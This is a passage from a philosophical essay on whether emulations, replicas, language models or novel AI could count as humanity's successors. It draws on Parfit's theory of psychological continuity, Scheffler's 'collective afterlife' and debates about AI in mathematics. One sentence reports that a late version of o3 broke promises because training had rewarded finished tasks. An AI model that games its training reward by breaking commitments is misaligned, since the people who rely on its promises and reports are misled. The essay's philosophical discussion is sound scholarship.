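Producing a machine can give us duties to it, but having a duty to someone is different from having someone to carry on from you. A parent might object that she wants her son to outlive her even if he ignores everything she cared about. But she also brought him up and loves him, and he has her accent and many of her jokes. The machine is more like a son she gave up at birth, who knows nothing about her and never asks. She may care a good deal about whether he is well and feel partly responsible if he isn't, and we could owe the machine a decent existence for the same reason. Such a duty would not lead the mathematician to return to her work.

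An heir can take up someone's work without agreeing with it. If it reads the half-proof, finds a fatal mistake and throws the proof away, it has treated the work as a good colleague would. But using what we leave is not enough by itself, because then the spruce in the machine's walls would also count as taking up our work.

Scheffler considers something close to this position in his footnote. He suggests that we may mainly need successors who share our values and try to keep our traditions going. Nonhuman persons might then do as well as humans, and humans without our values would not help. He doesn't think this can be a complete account, because we want human beings to survive even though they will drop some of our values.

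Transmission can account for part of that wish, because it doesn't require heirs to remember us or to keep everything. Nobody knows who first saved wheat seed for planting, but we still grow wheat for much the same reason they did. People fifty thousand years from now may have forgotten our names, languages and most of our opinions, but much of what they know will have come down to them through people who learned it from us. The strangers will have learned nothing from us, however much they happen to agree with us. Transmission accounts less well for the bus driver, who may simply want there to be people, in which case both the finders and the androids would be second best for him.

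Making our own heirs is still very important in practice. The last generation can't count on aliens, so if it wants heirs it will have to make them, which also gives it some say in what they learn first. Johnston warns against treating a necessary condition of valuable things as more important than the things themselves, since we would then have to treasure the Big Bang. Making our own heirs may be a necessary condition of this kind.

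### Who counts as "us"

Some philosophers define existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, in ways that give production a larger role. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* collects several of these definitions. Bostrom's concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or the permanent loss of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to. Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase covers the machine that used the spruce as insulation but excludes the finders, who come from another planet.

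Sauchelli asks what "us" refers to when people say that AI might kill us all. The word has to be broad enough to cover our distant descendants and narrow enough to leave out a hostile AI. He argues that the answer depends on what kind of thing each of us is, and compares two popular theories.

*Animalism* is the view that we are biological organisms. An animalist can extend "us" to later species with the right ancestry and enough of our traits, such as language and tool use, but not to a machine with no biology. Sauchelli imagines the environment deteriorating so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. Even if the procedure succeeded, an animalist would have to call it our extinction, but Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not.

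On the *psychological approach*, we are minds or selves. An AI could then be one of us if it had the mental features essential to us, perhaps including memory, character and consciousness. If consciousness is essential and needs living tissue, digital machines cannot qualify. But if a mind depends only on how a system functions, some AI systems could be among "us", and a future with them but no *Homo sapiens* could still include us. Sauchelli gives an example of such a future, in which machines try to save the last humans from an environmental catastrophe and fail. He doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he is not yet convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in anything non-biological.

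The psychological approach has an odd consequence for the imaginary test. If having the right kind of mind is enough to make someone one of us, the strangers already count as some of us, and "we" would survive on their planet whatever happened here. That may be the right account of what we are, but it would not comfort the last generation, who wanted somebody to carry on from them. An heir also need not be one of us, since the finders could finish the cello even if they were not.

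Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement. According to Sauchelli, she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies in particular go on existing and achieving things. This definition would exclude every candidate in the table, even a perfect emulation of your sister. Sauchelli objects that we would need a good reason why such kinship should matter before we let it guide our choices. That demand is fair when governments are choosing policies, but someone who shares Metz's view could answer that people don't usually need a further reason for their attachments, and that nobody asks a widower to justify having wanted his wife in particular to live.

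### Extinction with and without successors

Because "humanity" has these different meanings, people can agree that we should prevent human extinction but want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes one person who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and another who would be happy to see a superior species replace it. Both can say "I oppose human extinction", because the second person counts the replacements as human. Torres thinks the sentence is meaningless until the speaker explains it. Torres classifies the second view as a form of *pro-extinctionism*, the view that our species should die out, and says it has become pervasive in powerful parts of the technology industry.

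Torres also distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. Some people think extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, since people who never exist can't miss anything. Others think the absence of future people would be bad too, and perhaps much worse.

The afterlife conjecture gives people in the first camp a reason to care about successors as well. Everyone in the infertile world can live a full life, but if Scheffler is right, the prospect of Being Extinct would make the last generation miserable, and their misery is part of Going Extinct. Suitable heirs could relieve much of that misery, even if there is nothing bad about an empty universe.

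Vilaça's 2026 reply is to a different article, in which Torres says that philosophers lack a robust framework for the question of whether it would be bad if an artificial superintelligence caused our extinction. Vilaça answers that Torres has not reviewed enough of the literature to know this, and reports that a Google Scholar search for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework" found 259 results. This is weak evidence, as Vilaça partly admits, because many of the results may be irrelevant. But he is right that the burden of proof is on Torres. He also worries that an imagined superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat that draws attention away from dangers for which there is better evidence.

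Vilaça's best point is that Torres's label "digital eugenics" hardly fits people who propose robot replicas only as a last resort. He quotes Torres's statement elsewhere that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether", but planning for extinction doesn't mean wanting it. Shiller, who would have us dwindle so that happier creatures can take our place, is much closer to what Torres has in mind.

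Vilaça doesn't dispute the difference between extinction with successors and extinction without them, and he counts the conflicting ideas of what it means to be human among the "interesting clues" in Torres's article. But "with successors" is too broad a category for the collective afterlife, because it includes both the androids, who carry on our work, and the machine that never read a book.

### What surveys have asked

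No published survey seems to have asked people whether emulations or AI systems would count as humanity continuing. One survey of philosophers came fairly close. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* carries Torres's invitation to professors and students to answer roughly 50 questions anonymously, and it raises the issue of what we should think if a new species of humans replaced us. According to a reply in the comments, most of the questions are about *terminal extinction*, in which the population falls to zero permanently and leaves no successors, while others are about *phyletic extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. Several readers complained that questions were ambiguous or badly phrased, and no results appear to have been published.

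Surveys of the general public have asked about related subjects. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) questioned 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, which they describe as the first nationally representative survey on the topic. They found majority support for banning sentient AI, but that support applies to a world in which humanity has other options. Someone could want the ban today and still welcome conscious machines if no more children were being born.

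Thornton studied attitudes to mind uploading using a website that tells the stories of two fictional uploaded characters. Over a few years, awareness of the idea barely changed, but people became more favourable to it, and more said they would upload if their body were dying. Someone could choose to upload to escape their own death without thinking that a world of uploads would make up for the missing generations.

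University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed Americans about AI in science and technology. Of the respondents, 64.4% thought AI would make it "too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 65.9% thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. Almost half (49.5%) rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The first answer is the most suggestive, but people who gave it may have been thinking of fake videos, and being unable to tell whether something is human doesn't mean accepting it as an heir.

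Researchers could describe the androids, the strangers and the finders to people and ask which would make it worth going back to work. They would also need to describe the machine that ignores us, because respondents asked about "AI successors" in general would have to guess whether the AI had read anything we wrote.

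## Whether it matters that their minds derive from ours, or only what they do

The androids in that comparison think like us by chance, and the finders grew up without hearing of us. Human minds, however, shaped the minds of emulations and language models from the start, which seems like it should make them better heirs. But how close does the connection have to be, and does it matter how it came about? The philosopher Derek Parfit gave influential answers to both questions for a single person.

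### Parfit's three versions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. Another machine, on Mars, uses the record to build an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button that started the scan and has the cut Parfit got while shaving that morning. Parfit asks whether he has travelled to Mars or died.

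His answer depends on what he calls psychological connections. You are connected to your earlier self when you remember something she experienced, carry out an intention she formed, or still have one of her beliefs or desires. You are *strongly connected* to her if you have at least half as many of these links to her as nearly everyone has to themselves a day earlier. Hardly anyone is strongly connected to the person they were twenty years ago, but each day you are strongly connected to the person you were the day before. Overlapping chains of these strong connections make up *psychological continuity*.

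On the theory Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, a later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you, the chain has not branched to produce two of you, and the continuity has the right kind of cause. The theory has three versions, which accept different causes:

- The *Narrow* version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of your brain.
- The *Wide* version accepts any reliable cause.
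- The *Widest* version accepts any cause at all.

The copy on Mars fails the Narrow version and passes the other two, as would an emulation made from an accurate scan. The Wide and Widest versions differ on unreliable methods. If a scanner ruins nine brains out of ten but happens to get the violin maker's right, she has survived only on the Widest version.

Parfit doesn't think we need to choose between them. He compares the copy to a blind person with artificial eyes, which send her optic nerve the same signals healthy eyes would. People might argue about whether she really sees, but what she has is as good as seeing. Similarly, he thinks continuity with an abnormal cause is about as good as ordinary survival, even if we decide not to call it survival.

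In a second story, the scanner leaves Parfit alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his copy on Mars by video. The copy promises to look after his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing. Parfit admits that the copy could finish it as well as he could, since it has all his drafts and intentions. This consoles him a little. A good colleague who had only the drafts might console him too, though probably less.

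### From a person to a population

The last generation is in a position like the dying Parfit's, except that it needs a whole population to take over. We can say that a later population psychologically continues an earlier one if its members got most of their beliefs, skills, aims and character from the earlier members, directly or through others. Under this definition, it no longer matters which person a trait came from.

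The normal cause also changes. No brain survives from one generation to the next. Children normally come to think like the people before them because they are born with human brains and grow up among people who talk to them, teach them and tell them off. With that as the normal cause, Parfit's three versions sort the candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Narrow: normal cause | Wide: any reliable cause | Widest: any cause |
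|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | No, because of the scan | Yes, if scans are accurate | Yes |
| Replica | No | Partly, since records capture opinions better than conduct | Yes, for whatever came from people |
| Language model | No | Yes for concepts, less clearly for values | Yes, for whatever came from people |
| Artificial offspring brought up by people | Only if a human birth and brain aren't essential | Yes, if the upbringing works | Yes |
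| Novel AI | No | No | No |

The Narrow version excludes an emulation, whose mind is the closest to a human one, but might include an android that was raised in a human family and thinks rather differently from us. That makes it a poor guide to who would be a good heir.

Replicas resemble people in general better than they resemble the individuals they copy. When the records don't show whether the violin maker would have gone to hear her friend play, a replica built on a language model will guess from what people like her tend to do. The guess will be wrong if she was unusual. But it is still based on human behavior, so a society of such replicas would have inherited its habits from us even where each replica was wrong about the person it was imitating.

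Even the Widest version excludes a novel AI, because that version still requires the contents of our minds to have caused the contents of the AI's mind in some way. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences fail this test, even though professionals also play some of them. A novel AI could learn from us later, though, and whatever it learned would count.

### Why generations are not one long-lived person

Human generations don't meet Parfit's standard either. Children don't remember their parents' lives, and they have far fewer than half as many connections with their parents as people have with themselves from one day to the next. Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memories into Jane's brain, so that she seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, a city she has never visited. Emulations might one day hand down memories this way, but people never have. If heirs had to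 meet Parfit's standard, no generation in history would have had any.

The rule against branching doesn't carry over either. Parfit needs it because two people can't both be identical to one earlier person. But a violin maker can have two apprentices succeed her, and her tradition is probably safer with two.

Parfit considers direct connections more important than long chains, which is plausible for a person's own future. Applied to a population, though, this would mean that people in the distant future hardly matter to us. If each generation got half its outlook from the one before and worked out the rest for itself, less than a thousandth of our outlook would be left after ten generations, since (1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024. Yet people want humanity to last much longer than that, and Scheffler doesn't expect our descendants to go on agreeing with us. People seem to want an unbroken chain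 of generations, even if the distant ones are very unlike them.

Parfit's remarks about clubs apply more directly to populations. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Unless the old rules cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such questions *empty*. Whether humanity survives in its machines may sometimes be an empty question too. Suppose machines replace human babies one at a time, and each new machine learns slightly less from people than the one before, until the newest learn nothing. No single replacement would mark the end of humanity. The last people alive could still have good reasons to prefer the earlier machines, but these reasons would have to concern what the machines had learned from people, not whether they were "really"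 humanity.

### Surviving through one's work

Altshuler argues that future generations matter to us largely because we ourselves partly survive through them. If he is right, it should matter a great deal whether our heirs' thoughts come from ours.

Altshuler begins with Scheffler's comparison between our own deaths and the end of humanity, from which Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own. Altshuler thinks this comparison is unfair because we have always known that we will die and have chosen our projects accordingly. A fair test would involve beings who had always believed they were immortal and had chosen projects to suit, such as recording the death of every star. If they learned that they would die within decades, most of their projects would probably collapse too. Altshuler suggests that we have adapted to being mortal partly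 by relying on later people to continue our work.

He then argues that this reliance is itself a wish to survive. People try to leave traces that express who they were, such as works of art or other people's memories of them. Parfit wrote that although nobody after his death would be directly connected to him, some people might remember him, have thoughts influenced by his, or act on his advice. Seeing this made his death seem less bad to him. Altshuler takes these looser connections as a model of partial survival. A trace provides such survival only if it produces further experiences in someone, so a manuscript that nobody opens does not provide it.

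Altshuler claims in his abstract that the collective afterlife can give meaning to our projects only because it offers this measure of personal survival. In his conclusion, he more cautiously allows that we may have other reasons to value the afterlife, and suspects only that the wish to survive plays a significant part. Scheffler gives him some support. He describes how people use traditions and groups to extend themselves into the future, then adds that "Only survival could give us all of what we want".

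The stronger claim is harder to defend if the last generation can survive by uploading itself. Its members would then survive far more fully than they could in the memories of strangers, but a cancer researcher would still have no future patients, and a teacher would run out of pupils. Altshuler could reply that these are the projects of mortals, and that the uploads would in time find others that suited them better. They might, but that wouldn't save their existing projects, which are the ones whose value is in question.

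The cautious version is more plausible, and it supports only a limited kind of derivation. If a novel AI studies the violin maker's notes and changes how it carves as a result, it continues her in Altshuler's sense, much as an apprentice would. An emulation of a tax lawyer who never heard of her doesn't, despite having an entirely human mind. Altshuler says that the afterlife we need is "perhaps not necessarily a human one". He thinks animal species that we might save from extinction would be a weak replacement, because they couldn't respond to anything individual about us. A machine that read our books could respond to such things.

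### Values that descend from ours

Values can also be handed down piecemeal. Cholbi, summarising Scheffler's view that people want what they value to last, remarks in passing that we hope later generations will preserve our values, or perhaps other values that are causal descendants of ours. His remark helps explain why someone might want humanity to continue while expecting its values to change.

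Suppose the apprentice comes to like thick varnish. The violin maker taught him to trust his ears, and he has found that on one kind of spruce a thick coat sounds better. His opinion contradicts hers but comes from something she cared about more. A novel AI might avoid thick varnish because it dries slowly, and so agree with her without having inherited anything from her.

Having some causal history in our values is too easy a test, though. The late version of o3 broke promises because training had rewarded finished tasks, which its developers do value. Its habit descends from one of their values, but they would not want it carried on. Parfit's Narrow version helps here. It treats a change of character as continuous if the person brought it about deliberately or it came naturally from age and experience, but not if somebody tampered with her brain to produce a radical change she didn't want.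 We could likewise require that new values grow out of old ones through argument and experience, in ways that people who held the old values could follow. The apprentice's change of mind passes this test, and a machine could pass it too, as long as it could be persuaded of things and had not merely adjusted to a score.

The main argument of Cholbi's paper points the other way. He describes people who don't wish for their own story to continue and judge the future only by how much good experience it contains. Some might be what the philosopher Galen Strawson calls *Episodic*, meaning they don't feel that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. These people could still hope that humanity lasts, because a longer future has room for more that is worthwhile. To them, a musical tradition is valuable only because music is, and preserving it just means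 promoting more good music.

Cholbi doesn't choose between this outlook and Scheffler's. But people who hold this outlook have no reason to care where the musicians' minds came from. For them it is enough that somebody carries on the activities that make life good, though it is still hard to say when a machine is carrying on the same activity.

### Results, reasons and understanding

Suppose a robot turns a bedridden patient over every two hours. A *thin* description of what it does includes only the outcome: she doesn't get bedsores. A *thick* description also includes why the robot turns her and what it understands. A good nurse turns her because she is uncomfortable, and notices when she winces. The robot achieves the same outcome, but perhaps without the nurse's reasons or understanding.

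Mathematics is a good test of the difference because its results are unusually easy to separate from the rest of mathematicians' work, and AI now produces those results. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model settled a problem open since 1939 in July 2026, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes ten open problems solved by OpenAI. One solution was a lower bound in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

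If mathematics is just the production of correct answers, these systems already do it at the highest level, and any machine that matched them would be carrying it on. But so would a much simpler program that writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that has a proof. (It is useless in practice, because with 50 symbols there are 50<sup>100</sup> strings of length 100, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.) The program would print deep theorems and pointless ones without distinguishing between them, and nobody who loved mathematics would be comforted to know that it was still running.

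People do mathematics for many different reasons, which is a problem for any added requirement that the heirs would have to do it for the right ones. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026. He has often found beauty in the subject, but he most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. A mathematician writing in Boston Review observes that his colleagues like to say they are after "understanding" partly because earning a living by playing doesn't sound serious. He found the word "understand" in nine out of ten of his department's grant abstracts that year.

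So no single motive can define the activity without excluding some of the people who are best at it. Motives still matter in choosing an heir, for the same reason it mattered whether a machine was making violins only to earn marks.

### What the Fields medalists want to protect

The view that understanding defines mathematics has more support. In September 2026, a week after AI had solved another of the field's biggest problems, 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

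Their argument is partly historical. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new method. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the method until it fitted into a textbook, and a few such methods became tools that everybody uses. An AI can solve a famous problem without any of this happening afterwards. Gowers has noticed that nearly all the most celebrated AI results are counterexamples, though he says that models can find difficult proofs too. A counterexample can settle a question that people have worked on for decades without explaining why the answer is no.

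*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further, arguing that what machines produce was always the "residue" of mathematical work rather than its product. It cites William Thurston, an earlier Fields medalist, who thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medalists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as when computers began to help with proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures, takes thousands of pages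 written over decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. It may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI has produced.

Nguyen's example shows that a community can understand something that no single member fully understands. It doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that a result nobody has interpreted is already understood. So the two sides disagree less about what mathematics is for than about whether people will keep up.

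In the infertile world, there will eventually be no people to keep up. The medalists say that without mathematicians willing to develop them, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive", and the human chain of transmission would be lost. If the understanding has to be human, no machine except perhaps an emulation can carry mathematics on. But the medalists are describing a world that still has human mathematicians. They want to protect the work of isolating a method, connecting it to earlier ideas, simplifying it, teaching it and asking new questions. A community of machines might do all of this for one another.

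### How much like us they would have to be

To do mathematics in this thick sense, the machines would need minds like ours in some respects. They would have to want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, and find some proofs more illuminating than others. They might even need some of our limitations. People look for short proofs partly because they can't keep ten thousand pages in mind. A machine that could might never shorten its proofs, and what it regarded as an explanation might be no use to a human reader.

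None of this requires the machines' minds to derive from ours. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and neither understood it any less for that. If a novel AI worked out number theory by itself and could tell which of its proofs explained something, it would understand it as well as an emulation of a number theorist does.

Someone who thinks that only minds copied from ours will do therefore needs a further argument. One might be that we can be more confident about a copy. We know that the original mathematician understood her subject, so a faithful emulation probably does too, whereas a novel AI might only appear to. Doubts about consciousness raise the same problem. This difference in confidence is a good reason to prefer the emulation when we are unsure, but it would no longer apply if we found better ways to test for understanding.

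Another possibility is that mathematical taste can't be written down, and that people acquire it only by working with others who have it. The medalists say that ideas spread through talks and private discussions as well as careful writing. If taste works like this, heirs would have to spend time with mathematicians, as the violin maker's apprentice spent ten years working beside her. But he learned her craft without being a copy of her, and a novel AI could serve an apprenticeship too.

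Novel AI could inherit mathematics fairly easily, because mathematics requires relatively little resemblance to us. Violin making requires much more, and a comedian's heir would need to know what embarrassment is like. Deriving a mind from human ones is the most dependable way we know to get the resemblance that activities like violin making and comedy require. This is a strong practical reason to prefer emulations, or language models whose training has kept their values intact.

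Even on a thick description of mathematics, an AI that does mathematics continues ours only if ours has been passed on to it. Altshuler, following Scheffler, suggests that creative work gets some of its value from contributing to an ongoing conversation. A novel AI that had worked out number theory on its own would not yet have joined that conversation.
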